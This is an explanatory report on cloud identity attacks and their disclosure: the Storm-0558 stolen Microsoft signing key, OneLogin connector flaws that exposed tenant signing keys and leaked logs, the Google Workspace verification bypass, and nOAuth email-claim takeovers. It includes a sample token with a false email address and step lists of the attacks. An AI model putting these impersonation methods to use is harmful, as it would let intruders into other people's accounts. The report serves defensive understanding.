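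These figures come from Microsoft's investigation, since only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Its first estimate, in July 2023, was about 25 organizations. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

The group could have accessed essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. Microsoft believes the group chose to access only a few, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection.

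### The log behind the discovery

On 15 June 2023, the State Department's security team detected anomalies in access to the department's mail, and the next day a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to messages in Exchange Online. The department's analysts had used this log to list every application that normally opened mailboxes and what each usually did, so that they could spot unusual activity. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

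State could read this log only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 license for government agencies, which included a premium auditing product. Few of the other victims, if any, had paid for it. State also needed the skill to interpret the log. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in detail, and State's team had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like.

The log was the only record that the intruders could not avoid creating. CISA established this by generating tokens through Outlook on the web and using them to imitate how the group had extracted email. Customers without the premium license could not access the log.

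After the discovery, Microsoft switched on detailed logging for known victims who lacked the license, but it had not collected these logs for them before then. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that intruders had taken data two days earlier. Logs Microsoft supplied later showed that the intruders had first got in on 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity because the British victims had no detailed logs. It also spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft had initially advised that the group was probably stealing tokens from those devices.

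The Board wanted providers to stop charging for security logs. Microsoft had already changed its policy by the time the Board reported, and the Board wrote that the company had sold such logging as a paid extra "until recently". The change removed the price barrier that had kept other victims from seeing what the State Department saw. Customers still had to analyze the logs, which the Board thought would be difficult for smaller organizations.

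### From the first report to the repair

Microsoft's investigators first suspected the usual cause, malware that stole genuine tokens from users' computers. They ruled this out when they could not match the group's access to any token in Microsoft's records. They then suspected a stolen enterprise key, but by 26 June they had found that it was a consumer key.

This discovery also gave investigators a way to find the other victims. Microsoft explained that none of its systems signed enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so every request that used such a token came from the intruders. Microsoft could have looked for these requests earlier, but it had no alert for them.

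According to Microsoft, the repair took about a week. On 26 June it blocked the token renewal method the group had exploited in Outlook on the web, and the next day it stopped the service from accepting tokens signed with the stolen key. On 29 June it revoked every consumer key that had been valid at the time of the intrusion, and on 3 July it blocked tokens the group had already made for personal accounts. The Board dates the invalidation of the key to 24 June, but this is hard to reconcile with its own finding that Microsoft identified the key's role around 26 June. The group soon turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests it had no other working key.

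Microsoft also added the scope check to its libraries. This was a more lasting fix than correcting only the mail service, because other developers could have made the same assumption.

Customers did not need to install a fix, but they needed to know that someone had read their mail. Many did not recognize the warnings. Microsoft emailed Bacon to tell him to change his password. He thought the email might be fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. He learned of the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

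### Microsoft's changing account of the theft

Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. On 6 September 2023 it announced that it had finished its technical investigation and described a probable sequence of events. In April 2021, a consumer signing system had crashed and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump. A software error had left the key in the copy. Staff had then moved the copy to a less protected network for debugging, where Storm-0558 could have reached it through an engineer's account it had taken over. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft.

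The engineer's account was breached. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network, and the intruders used that access in 2021 to look for information about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this breach with the theft of the key.

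Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It realized soon after publication that its account was inaccurate and told the Board so in November 2023, but it did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, a week after answering another of the Board's written questions on the subject. In the correction, Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was still that mistakes by its staff had let the key leave the secure environment, and that the group had then found it through the engineer's account.

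Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board rightly disagreed. Nobody could say how the group had obtained the key, whether the same route was still open, or whether the group had taken other keys, yet a customer who believed the September account would have concluded that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

### The Board's judgment

The Board completed its report on 20 March 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The report concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft cooperated fully with the review.

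The argument for "preventable" is that Microsoft could have stopped the group at several points. The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing consumer keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up an alert for old keys. A scope check in the mail service would have protected the State Department and every other organization, but not the personal accounts. An alert for tokens that Microsoft's own systems could not have produced might have exposed the group without a customer's help.

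The Cyber Safety Review Board also compared Microsoft with its competitors and found that each safeguard it recommended was already in use by at least one major provider. After Operation Aurora, Google had rebuilt its identity system to record as many tokens as possible in a database when it issued them, so that it could recognize a token it had never issued. Amazon's cloud used keys that authorized only a specific request, and Oracle's required each tenant to have its own key pair.

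This shows that each safeguard was feasible, but not that any provider had all of them. Some also have limits, and the Board noted that checking tokens against a database does not work for outside applications that rely on a cloud provider's logins. The case against Microsoft is strongest on the old key, because Microsoft had already decided to retire it and needed no new technology to do so. Microsoft stopped replacing keys because it feared another outage, which was a real concern, but this left the old key in service with nobody monitoring its age.

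### What came of the recommendations

The Board made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud providers and the US government. A few days after publication, Board member Rob Joyce wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to deal with its outdated systems. He connected this work with the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft had announced in November 2023. Geller (2026) reports in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that by September 2026 Microsoft's leaders were saying their overhaul was producing results, though this is the company's assessment of itself.

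The actor-token flaw offers some independent evidence of Microsoft's progress on the Board's recommendations, because Mollema found it 15 months after the Board's report. The Board had asked providers to publish a CVE for every vulnerability in their clouds, even if customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft published one for this flaw. The Board also wanted providers to log all access to customers' business data and let customers read the logs at no extra charge. Customers generally had no such log for directory data read through Azure AD Graph until early 2026. The Board also recommended that all of a provider's services validate tokens with the same libraries, and Microsoft was still moving its applications to standard components in September 2025.

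The Board had intended CISA to check every year which safeguards the major providers had adopted, and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer. This would have given customers better evidence than the providers' own statements. But *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA has since lost around 1,000 workers, which leaves fewer people for such work.

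In January 2025, before the Board could follow up, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Board. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals halted the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into US telephone companies. Four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the Board in May 2025. In their letter, included in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), they singled out the Microsoft review for its advice on authentication, logging and public communication.

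Even the Board's supporters thought it could be improved. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) says the Board had a reputation as a "well-intentioned but imperfect" tool. An article in Lawfare proposed that the Board's staff track whether anyone carried out its recommendations, as US air-accident investigators do with theirs.

Members of Congress have since proposed successors. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a five-member board that could compel witnesses to testify, whereas companies assisted the old Board voluntarily. The new board would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). An intrusion by people with a stolen key, such as Storm-0558's, might therefore fall outside its main task.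 In November 2026 lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### A stolen key compared with a free tenant

Storm-0558 needed a signing key that Microsoft guarded and a service that would wrongly accept tokens signed with it. Obtaining the key may have taken a long intrusion into Microsoft's network by a group with about two decades of experience. Even CISA could not reproduce the forgery, because it did not have the key. The actor-token attack, by contrast, required only the attacker's own tenant and two identifiers that were public or easy to guess. Far more people could have used it, without first breaking into Microsoft.

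The need for a signing key also made the 2023 flaw harder for independent researchers to find. Testing whether Exchange Online would accept a company token signed with a consumer key required that key, which only Microsoft or someone who had stolen it would have. Any attacker with a tenant could exploit the actor-token flaw, but this also meant that a researcher could find and report it.

Better key protection helps against only one of these attacks. Microsoft could have stopped Storm-0558 by retiring the 2016 key on time or by checking incoming tokens against a database of those it had issued. Neither measure would have stopped someone with an actor token, because Entra ID had issued that token with a current key.

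## OneLogin: from a trial account to a customer's signing key

OneLogin, an identity provider owned by One Identity, gave out its customers' signing keys through an ordinary programming interface, whereas the key that Storm-0558 obtained was one Microsoft had meant to keep secret. Anyone who presented a customer's directory token, a string that identifies one customer's list of users, received a key that let them log in as any of those users. In February 2025 Julian Catrambone of the security firm SpecterOps received another customer's directory token and used it to get that customer's key. He reported the flaw, and no evidence has emerged that anyone exploited it maliciously.

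### What the connector does

Many companies keep their user accounts and passwords in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software for a company's own servers. To use OneLogin with it, a company installs a program called the Active Directory Connector on one of its Windows servers. The connector copies users to OneLogin, so new employees can log in at once and departing ones lose access. When an employee types a password into OneLogin's login page, OneLogin passes it to the connector, which checks it against Active Directory. OneLogin's *Active Directory Integration* presents this as a safety feature, because OneLogin doesn't have to store the company's passwords.

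The signing key probably belongs to another feature, which OneLogin's *Configuring Windows Domain Authentication (aka Desktop Single Sign-On)* describes. An employee who has already logged in to Windows can enter OneLogin without logging in again, because the connector writes and signs a token naming the employee and has it delivered to OneLogin. The connector acts as the identity provider and OneLogin as the relying application.

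OneLogin also has to know which customer a connector belongs to, so it issues a 40-character token for each directory, and an administrator enters the token during installation. The connector then stored a directory token in the Windows settings on the customer's server.

### Three credentials in one response

SpecterOps' *OneLogin, Many Issues* (2025) describes how Catrambone signed up for a free trial tenant and connected it to a small test network with a single user. He built on the work of another researcher, Adam Chester, who had documented the interface the connector uses to fetch its configuration. When Catrambone sent his own directory token to this interface, it returned three credentials that he could read without breaking any encryption.

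One was an API key that let him list the users in the directory. Another was a set of working Amazon credentials for a user account that OneLogin used to store connector logs. The third was his tenant's token-signing key.

The connector's code was easy to decompile, so Catrambone could see how it built its tokens. Each token named the directory as issuer, the customer's OneLogin account as audience, one user as subject, and an expiry time. He took the directory and account identifiers from the configuration response and the subject from the user list. He then wrote a short program that assembled these claims and signed them with the key. OneLogin accepted the token and logged him in to its portal as the user he had named.

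The interface returned the signing key because OneLogin held a copy and sent it to the connector. If each connector had generated its own key pair and sent OneLogin only the public key, the configuration response would not have contained a signing key.

### Why the key was enough

Suppose someone obtains the signing key of Ana's company and writes a token that names Ana. OneLogin verifies the signature and logs the intruder in as Ana. When the intruder opens the payroll application from the portal, OneLogin issues a genuine token for payroll, which passes the application's own checks.

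The intruder can do the same with every other application that Ana is allowed to open, then write another token for a colleague with different permissions. *CVE-2025-34063 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the effect as access to the portal and all the applications connected to it. The company would need a new signing key to stop the intruder. Changing Ana's password would not help, since the intruder never uses it.

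Internet2's *Handling the IdP Signing Key*, written for universities that run their own identity providers, calls the theft of such a key the "absolute worst thing that can happen" among organizations that accept one another's logins. A provider uses that key to sign statements to applications. With OneLogin's connector key, an attacker could instead deceive the provider itself, one step earlier, and reach the same applications.

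The key had some limits. It worked in only one tenant, in line with NIST's draft advice to restrict keys to small groups, so Catrambone could not use his trial tenant's key against anyone else. The tokens also named users that the connector had synchronized, so a company that followed OneLogin's advice not to have Active Directory authenticate the owner of its OneLogin account may have kept its most powerful account out of reach. Catrambone did not report whether a forged token would have passed in a tenant that required a second factor after a Windows login.

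To get into another tenant, he needed that tenant's directory token. An attacker would normally have to break into the customer's server to read it.

### The bucket that nobody owned

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in named buckets. Each name could belong to only one bucket across all ordinary customers, and anyone could register an unused name. OneLogin's configuration pointed to a bucket called `onelogin-adc-logs-production`. Catrambone tried to list its contents, and Amazon replied that no such bucket existed.

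He registered the name with a personal Amazon account. He then set the bucket's permissions so that OneLogin's logging user, whose credentials he had found in the configuration response, could write to it.

On 13 February 2025, log files from another customer's OneLogin tenant began to arrive. They contained a valid directory token and details of every user the customer had synchronized. NVD's *CVE-2025-34064 Detail* attributes the leak to the connector, which sent logs to a fixed bucket name without checking who owned the bucket. S3 already let a program specify which account it expected to own a bucket, and rejected the upload if the owner was someone else. OneLogin could also have prevented the leak by keeping the bucket name registered.

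Catrambone used the directory token to retrieve the customer's user list and signing key, then made valid tokens for users on the list. According to SpecterOps, he could have impersonated any of them and opened their assigned applications. He did not report logging in to the customer's portal or opening any application, and he took the matter back to OneLogin.

An attacker could have done all this with a free trial tenant and an Amazon account, but could not have chosen the victim. Catrambone had to wait for logs to arrive and reported receiving them from only one customer. With the actor-token flaw, by contrast, an attacker could have picked almost any Entra ID tenant. OneLogin never publicly explained why this customer's logs went to the bucket or whether other connectors might have sent logs there too, so nobody outside the company can say how many tenants an attacker would have reached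 by waiting longer.

The customer had little chance of noticing. Its own connector was sending the logs to a bucket with OneLogin's name on it, and Catrambone's requests for the users and the key went to OneLogin's servers. If he had logged in with a forged token, OneLogin's audit trail should have recorded the login, but probably as a real employee's.

SpecterOps advises customers to restrict which machines can communicate with OneLogin's interfaces and with the connector. This would make it harder to steal a directory token from the customer's server, and it might also have stopped the logs from leaving if the server could contact only OneLogin's own addresses. But it could not have stopped an outsider who already had the token from sending it to OneLogin from another network.

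### The handling of the report

Catrambone reported the flaw on 9 December 2024 through a support page run by Quest, One Identity's parent company. Support staff acknowledged the report the next day. When he asked how to follow its progress, they told him to ask his account manager. He explained that he was not a customer and had no account manager.

On 13 January 2025 they told him they had closed the ticket and opened an internal one with a potential fix, which he could again track through an account manager. He found a customer support phone number, called it and had the case reopened. Two days later, support advised him to look for his ticket number in the notes for each new release. The case closed again on 7 February without further news, six days before the other customer's logs arrived.

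On 25 February he messaged a OneLogin employee on LinkedIn and asked them to forward the report to the security team. The team acknowledged it that day, 78 days after he first submitted it. He demonstrated the flaw in a video call on 28 February and handed over the bucket, which closed the route by which he had received the directory token.

The interface that returned the keys took longer to repair. On 17 March the Amazon credentials from the original report still worked. The security team said it was removing the vulnerable functions instead of only replacing the credentials. This was sensible, since the interface would have returned the new credentials too, but it left the old ones in use in the meantime. OneLogin missed Catrambone's next inquiry, in April, and on 14 May promised a fix that week.

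Catrambone asked OneLogin on 19 May to reactivate his trial tenant so he could test the new release. OneLogin replied that it would look into this, but he had heard nothing more by 2 June, when he announced that he would publish. On 9 June, six months after his report, OneLogin told him that it had fixed the flaw by correcting what the interface disclosed and adding encryption. He published the next day and noted that nobody had independently confirmed the fix.

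### One Identity's response

Unlike in the two Microsoft cases, customers had to act, because part of the faulty software ran on their own servers. One Identity first emailed them on 13 June, asking them to install version 6.1.5 of the connector. It made the upgrade mandatory in its second notice, and its fourth, *OneLogin Product Notification* (2025), warned that older versions would stop working on 30 September 2025. Without that deadline, a company that overlooked the emails could have kept running the old connector indefinitely. Version 6.1.5 was still the newest in August 2026. No independent test of the repair appears to have followed.

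One Identity's description of the incident differs from Catrambone's. In its *OneLogin Product Notification*, the company told administrators that only someone who already had administrative access to the customer's own infrastructure could carry out the attack. An attacker who reads the directory token from the customer's server would need that access, but Catrambone had no access to the other customer's infrastructure and received the token in a log file.

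The notice also attributed the data to "a single inactive account with no active production configuration", whereas SpecterOps described a customer's production tenant. Both may describe the same account, if the customer had stopped using OneLogin but left its connector running. The directory token was still valid, the interface returned a working key for it, and the method did not depend on the account being inactive.

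One Identity said it had also changed its internal procedures for escalating reports, which suggests it recognized what had gone wrong between December and February.

The official records divide the incident into four vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, a security firm that can assign CVE identifiers, issued the identifiers for three of them on 1 July 2025, and One Identity issued the fourth a day later.

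| Identifier | What it covers | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-34062 | The interface returned credentials to anyone with a valid directory token | 5.7 |
| CVE-2025-34063 | Anyone with the exposed signing key could impersonate the tenant's users | 10.0 |
| CVE-2025-34064 | The connector sent logs to a bucket without checking its owner | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-52925 | The connector mishandled the encryption of the directory token | 5.0 |

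An administrator who saw only One Identity's entry, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52925* (2025) reproduces in a single sentence, would have had no reason to suspect that the flaw exposed signing keys. The scores of 5.0 and 10.0 differ partly because they use different versions of the scoring system, but mostly because the records describe different things. The score of 10.0 is for an attacker who already has the signing key, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34062* (2025) rates the disclosure of that key at only 5.7. The score of 9.0 is the best guide to the cross-tenant attack because it reflects both the damage and the particular conditions the attack requires, such as an unclaimed bucket.

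CISA lists a proof of concept for the signing-key flaw but no active exploitation, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-34063* (2025).

### Application secrets: CVE-2025-59363

Another security firm, Clutch Security, found that a second OneLogin interface, which listed the applications in a customer's tenant, also returned the client secret of every application that used OpenID Connect. A client secret is a password that an application uses to identify itself to the identity provider. NVD's *CVE-2025-59363 Detail* (2025) explains that OneLogin should have returned the secret only when an administrator created the application.

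The flaw, which has a CVSS score of 7.7, was less serious than the connector flaw because the attacker needed a valid API credential for the victim's tenant, and OneLogin returned secrets only from that tenant. A client secret also identifies an application, not a person. To impersonate users, which The Hacker News (2025) reports was possible, an attacker would normally have needed something more, such as a code intercepted from a user's login.

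API credentials may not have been hard to get, since companies often share them with outside vendors. OneLogin's permission system typically gave each credential access to a wide range of functions, so a vendor that needed to read one setting could have collected the secrets of every OpenID Connect application its client used. Customers also could not restrict a credential to certain network addresses, so it worked from anywhere.

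Clutch estimated that the flaw could have affected 110,000 to 275,000 applications. Choda's *OneLogin API Flaw 2025* attributes this figure to typical deployments among OneLogin's more than 5,500 enterprise customers. That works out to 20 to 50 applications per customer. The estimate counts the secrets the interface could have returned, and neither Clutch nor OneLogin found that anyone had misused them.

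OneLogin handled this report faster. Clutch submitted it on 18 July 2025, received an acknowledgment four days later, and had to escalate the matter in late August. A technical call on 9 September confirmed that release 2025.3.0 contained the fix. The release stopped the interface from showing client secrets, but anyone who had already copied a secret could keep using it until the customer replaced it. Choda therefore recommends that customers consider replacing their secrets and check which vendors hold API credentials.

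## False email addresses in tokens: Google Workspace and nOAuth

An attacker needed a customer's signing key to forge a OneLogin token, but needs no key if they can get the identity provider to put someone else's email address in a genuine token. An application that identifies users by email address will then let the attacker into that person's account. Attackers did this in 2024 with Google Workspace accounts. Two security firms have demonstrated a similar attack through Entra ID, called nOAuth, on test accounts, and neither has reported malicious use.

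### Why applications look users up by email address

An application has to match each login to an account in its own database. Ana's payroll token had a subject claim for this purpose, `user-4821`, but most providers also include an email address, and many developers use that instead. According to SlashID, which sells login software, they do this because most companies want an address for each user anyway, so taking it from the token makes sign-up easier, and because few developers read the full OpenID Connect standard.

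Apps also use email addresses to connect different ways of logging in. Suppose Ana joins a design tool through a link sent to her work address, then months later clicks "Log in with Microsoft". The tool can find her old account by its address and attach the new login to it, which developers call merging. Without merging, Ana would see an empty account.

Email addresses make poor identifiers because they can be reassigned. Pamela Dingle's *The False Identifier Anti-pattern* (2023), written for Microsoft, gives the example of Fred Smith, who leaves a company before Frida Smith joins and gets his old address. An application that looks users up by address would show her Fred's data. One person, such as an accountant who works for three clients, can also have several accounts with the same address, and a merger can change everyone's address at once.

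OpenID Connect requires each provider to give a subject identifier to only one user and never reassign it. This identifier, combined with the issuer and, on Entra ID, the tenant, still identifies the right person after an email address is reassigned to someone else. An early draft on Bitbucket told developers not to treat email addresses as unique.

A subject's stability depends on the provider. GitLab's *OIDC sub claim is not stable* describes how the code-hosting service computed its subjects from a secret that could change. If the secret had changed, an application would no longer have recognized its users. Reusing a subject is more dangerous than changing it. Microsoft's *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (2026) warns that some outside issuers build the subjects of automated programs from reusable names, so a new program could inherit an old one's access.

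### Google checked one address and registered another

Google lets people try some Workspace services before they prove that they own their company's domain. In 2024 they could open an "Email Verified" account by confirming an email address. Google's description of the attack suggests roughly this sequence:

1. The attacker starts to create a Workspace account with Ana's work address.
2. Google requires proof that the applicant can read mail sent to that address.
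3. The attacker obtains a verification code for a different address, which they control, and submits it in a specially constructed request.
4. Google accepts the code without checking that it belongs to Ana's address, and marks her address as verified.
5. The attacker clicks "Sign in with Google" at an outside service, and Google vouches for them as Ana.

The missing check resembles the one in the actor-token flaw. Both the code and Ana's address were real, but Google's software did not check that the address it had verified was the one it was registering. According to *Google Workspace Authentication Vulnerability Allowed Thousands of Accounts to be Exposed* (Jackson, 2024), the fix prevents anyone from using a code generated for one address to validate another.

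Anu Yamunan, director of abuse and safety protections at Google Workspace, told KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, that the attackers had created "a few thousand" Workspace accounts without verifying the domains. Google said it had fixed the problem within 72 hours of discovering it. The number of Workspace accounts does not show how many accounts the attackers entered at other services, because they could have used one Workspace account at several of them. Yamunan said only that Google had seen such logins "in some cases". Google told one victim that someone appeared to have logged in to his Dropbox account this way.

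The attackers did not gain access to existing Gmail messages or Google files. None of the affected domains had previously been associated with Workspace, and Google found no abuse of its own services. Jackson writes that the flaw also gave the attackers access to Gmail, but this conflicts with KrebsOnSecurity's report that Gmail was available only to Workspace users who had proved control of their domain.

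Victims disputed Google's timeline. Yamunan said the attacks began in late June. A self-identified victim, commenting on KrebsOnSecurity's *Crooks Bypassed Google’s Email Verification to Create Workspace Accounts, Access 3rd-Party Services*, said they began in early June, cited a ticket in Google's bug tracker from 7 June, and said the fix came about a month later. Nobody has publicly confirmed the ticket's contents. If it described the same flaw, Google had a report weeks before the date it gave for the first attacks, and the 72 hours ran only from when Google recognized the problem.

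Another reader said impostors opened accounts for his domain in 2012 and July 2023. He said Google created the 2012 account without asking for any verification of the domain, so his report does not show that the bypass existed in 2012.

### How nOAuth works

With nOAuth, the attacker does not have to trick the provider's verification step, because Entra ID does not verify the address. An administrator can give a user in their own tenant almost any email address, including one at a domain that belongs to another company. Entra ID permits this partly because guests have addresses at their home organizations. An attacker with a tenant can therefore create a user with Ana's address and log in to the design tool with a token like this:

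```
{
  "iss": "https://login.provider.example/tenant-b",
  "aud": "design-tool",
  "tid": "tenant-b",
  "sub": "user-77",
  "email": "ana@company-a.example"
}
+ valid signature
```

Everything in the token except the email address correctly describes the attacker's account. The signature, issuer, audience and tenant pass validation, since the design tool accepts customers from any tenant. The tool should then look for `user-77` from tenant B, find no such user and offer to create an account. If it looks for Ana's email address instead, it signs the attacker in to her account.

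Omer Cohen of the login-software company Descope discovered the problem and disclosed it jointly with Microsoft on 20 June 2023. Descope tested hundreds of websites and applications and found "quite a few" vulnerable ones, including a design application with millions of monthly users. Two companies that provide login services to other applications also merged accounts without checking the address, which exposed all their customers that offered "Log in with Microsoft". When accounts were merged this way, the victim did not need a Microsoft account. Both companies fixed the problem within four days of hearing from Descope.

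Microsoft responded by omitting email addresses with unverified domains from tokens for new multi-tenant applications, which has been the default since June 2023. It also introduced `xms_edov`, a claim that indicates whether the domain has been verified. Microsoft's *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications* (2023) said the company now omitted unverified addresses for most applications and had notified the owners of those that had received them.

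Microsoft exempted multi-tenant applications whose users had already logged in with unverified addresses. Removing the addresses from tokens could have locked those users out, but the exemption meant that applications Microsoft knew were receiving unverified addresses continued to receive them. Developers can also turn unverified addresses back on.

An email address can count as verified because another provider vouches for it. Microsoft's *Migrate away from using email claims for user identification or authorization* includes addresses from Google accounts in this category, so an error in Google's verification could in principle affect an application that relies on Microsoft's verification.

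### How many applications remain vulnerable

In late 2024 the security firm Semperis tested whether applications had followed the advice. Eric Woodruff, its chief identity architect, started with the Entra App Gallery, Microsoft's catalog of outside applications that work with Entra ID. Of the gallery's 1,017 applications that used OpenID Connect, 104 let anyone sign up without going through a salesperson. For each, Semperis created an account from a "victim" tenant and tried to log in to it from an "attacker" tenant. Semperis controlled both tenants, so the tests exposed no real customer's data.

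Nine of the 104 applications were vulnerable. One was a human resources platform, which would normally hold employees' personal details. A person had to inspect each application after the attempted login, because some showed the same main screen whether the attacker had entered the victim's account or a new one.

Descope had focused on applications that merged logins from several providers, whereas Semperis tested whether an attacker could cross from one Entra ID tenant to another. An application that supported only Entra ID could be vulnerable too. Woodruff suspected that developers of these applications were less likely to verify email addresses because they did not expect two logins to match the same account.

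In SecurityWeek's *Thousands of SaaS Apps Could Still Be Susceptible to nOAuth*, Woodruff said there might be 150,000 online business applications worldwide. At the 9% rate, 13,500 of them would be vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* reported "at least 15,000".

Neither total is reliable. The 150,000 was a guess, and many of those applications may not use Entra ID. Applications with free sign-up may differ from those that companies buy through a salesperson. Even if the 104 applications had been a random sample, nine failures would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 5% to 16%, or about 7,000 to 23,000 of the 150,000. In his follow-up, Woodruff called any such total "guesswork". The tests do show that some applications in Microsoft's catalog were still vulnerable more than a year after the disclosure.

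Semperis reported its results to Microsoft in December 2024. Microsoft closed the case in April 2025, saying that someone had reported a fix, but Semperis found vulnerable applications again that April and May. In June, Microsoft told Semperis that developers who did not follow Microsoft's recommendations could have their applications removed from the gallery. Semperis (2025) reports that only some developers had fixed their applications by then.

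### Developments since the 2025 report

Semperis tested another 38 applications in October and November 2025 and found two vulnerable, bringing the total to 11 of 142, or about 8%. The slightly lower rate is not evidence of improvement, because the second group was small and consisted of different applications.

One of the two could do more damage than the applications Semperis had found before, because its users had allowed it to read and send their Microsoft 365 email and edit their calendars and contacts. To do this while users were away, it stored access tokens that Entra ID had issued after their genuine logins. An intruder who entered Ana's account through nOAuth would not see those tokens but could send email as her through the application, as Semperis demonstrated with a test user. A false login at an outside application could therefore give an attacker a way into the victim's Entra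 ID tenant.

Woodruff reported this to Microsoft on 18 November 2025 and asked it to stop sending unverified addresses altogether. On 3 December Microsoft rated the problem moderate and closed the case, adding that its product teams might introduce further protections. Semperis continued to rate it severe because the attack was easy and customers could not prevent it. In May 2026 Microsoft's documentation still described the exemption for older applications and the setting that turned unverified addresses back on.

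Shared login code can spread the mistake. NVD's *CVE-2024-21632* covers a component that developers add to their applications to support Microsoft logins. Before version 2.0.0, the component passed on the email address without checking it or giving developers a way to check it. Drupal (2026) announced in January that a module for Entra ID logins let an attacker take over any account on a website, including an administrator's, without credentials. Drupal attributed the flaw to insufficient validation of Microsoft's responses but did not specify whether the email address was the cause.

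The error still appears in new applications. According to the summary of the 2026 DEF CON talk *Impersonate Me*, the speaker, a member of Microsoft's Azure security team, encounters it daily when reviewing code.

### Buying a defunct company's domain

An attacker can also get a genuine email address by buying the domain it belongs to. Dylan Ayrey, co-founder of Truffle Security, described this in January 2025 in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*. He bought the domain of a failed startup, recreated former employees' addresses in Google Workspace, and used "Sign in with Google" to log in to their old accounts at services including Slack, Zoom and ChatGPT. He could not read the employees' old email, but the company's human resources systems contained social security numbers.

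Ayrey estimated that more than 10 million accounts might be at risk. He had found over 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale and assumed ten employees per company and ten services per employee. But he also wrote that only half of startups use Google Workspace for email. SC Media halved the total to account for this and arrived at several million. Both figures depend on assumed averages, and Ayrey tested only one domain.

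Google first declined to fix the problem. It reopened the report in December 2024, ten days after a security conference accepted Ayrey's talk, and paid him $1,337. Ayrey said Google was working on a fix, but the company later told SecurityWeek that none was necessary (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*). Google said that companies should close their accounts with outside services when they shut down, and that applications should identify users by the subject claim, which would differ between a former employee's account and a recreated one.

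Ayrey replied that the subject was unreliable. He quoted an unnamed engineer at a large technology company who said it changed in about 0.04% of Google logins, which affected hundreds of the company's users in one week. Google said it had no evidence of this. Even if the engineer was right, such rare changes are a weak reason to rely on email instead. An application could ask the affected users for further proof of identity, but an application that ignores the subject will let in the domain's buyer.

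Google's answer does not solve the whole problem, because some services let anyone with an account at a company's domain join its shared workspace. The domain's buyer can join as a new employee, with a new subject, and see a list of all the old employees. Ayrey therefore wanted Google to add a permanent identifier for each Google Workspace, so that a new owner who set up the domain again would get a different one. Entra ID's tenant identifier already serves this purpose.

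### The dispute over responsibility

Google and Microsoft both say developers should know not to use email addresses as identifiers. Microsoft warned against this in its documentation before Descope reported nOAuth, and Dingle points out that applications that do it violate OpenID Connect. SecurityWeek's article on nOAuth argues that Microsoft cannot fix the problem, because guest accounts need outside addresses and Microsoft cannot force developers to follow its rules.

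Entra ID may need to store a guest's outside address, but it does not have to put that address in every application's tokens. Microsoft already leaves it out for most applications. Woodruff notes that a developer who needs an address for sending messages can request it separately after the login. A careless developer could still misuse that address, but would no longer receive it alongside the proper identifier. The main objection to ending the exemption is that some people would be unable to log in until developers changed their code, but Microsoft has had since 2023 to prepare developers for the change.

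The providers have also made it harder for developers to recognize the correct choice. In *Microsoft OpenID connect* on Microsoft Learn, a developer who merged accounts by email asked how to tell whether Microsoft had verified an address, since Microsoft's tokens lacked the usual claim for this. Microsoft later offered the `xms_edov` claim. When Woodruff tried to enable it in 2025, Entra ID displayed a warning that it was not a valid optional claim, but it still appeared in the token.

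Google tells developers to identify users only by subject, but allows them to use the email address to check for an existing account. In separate instructions for checking tokens, Google says that if the address is marked as verified and the token names a Workspace domain, the user is the legitimate owner and the application may skip a password or other challenge. An application that merged accounts on this basis could admit the buyer of a defunct domain, even if it used the subject for every later login.

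Other security companies blame both Microsoft and the applications. CrowdStrike's *Adversaries Can “Log In with Microsoft” through the nOAuth Azure Active Directory* describes nOAuth as a flaw in Microsoft's directory combined with poorly integrated applications, and Legel (2023), in *Saying “No Thanks” to nOAuth*, writes for Okta that both the provider and the application must act. Both companies compete with Microsoft, but their conclusion fits how the attack works. It requires a provider that sends an unverified address and an application that trusts that address, so either one can stop the attack. Google bears more of the blame for the 2024 attacks, because it told applications that it had verified addresses when it had not.

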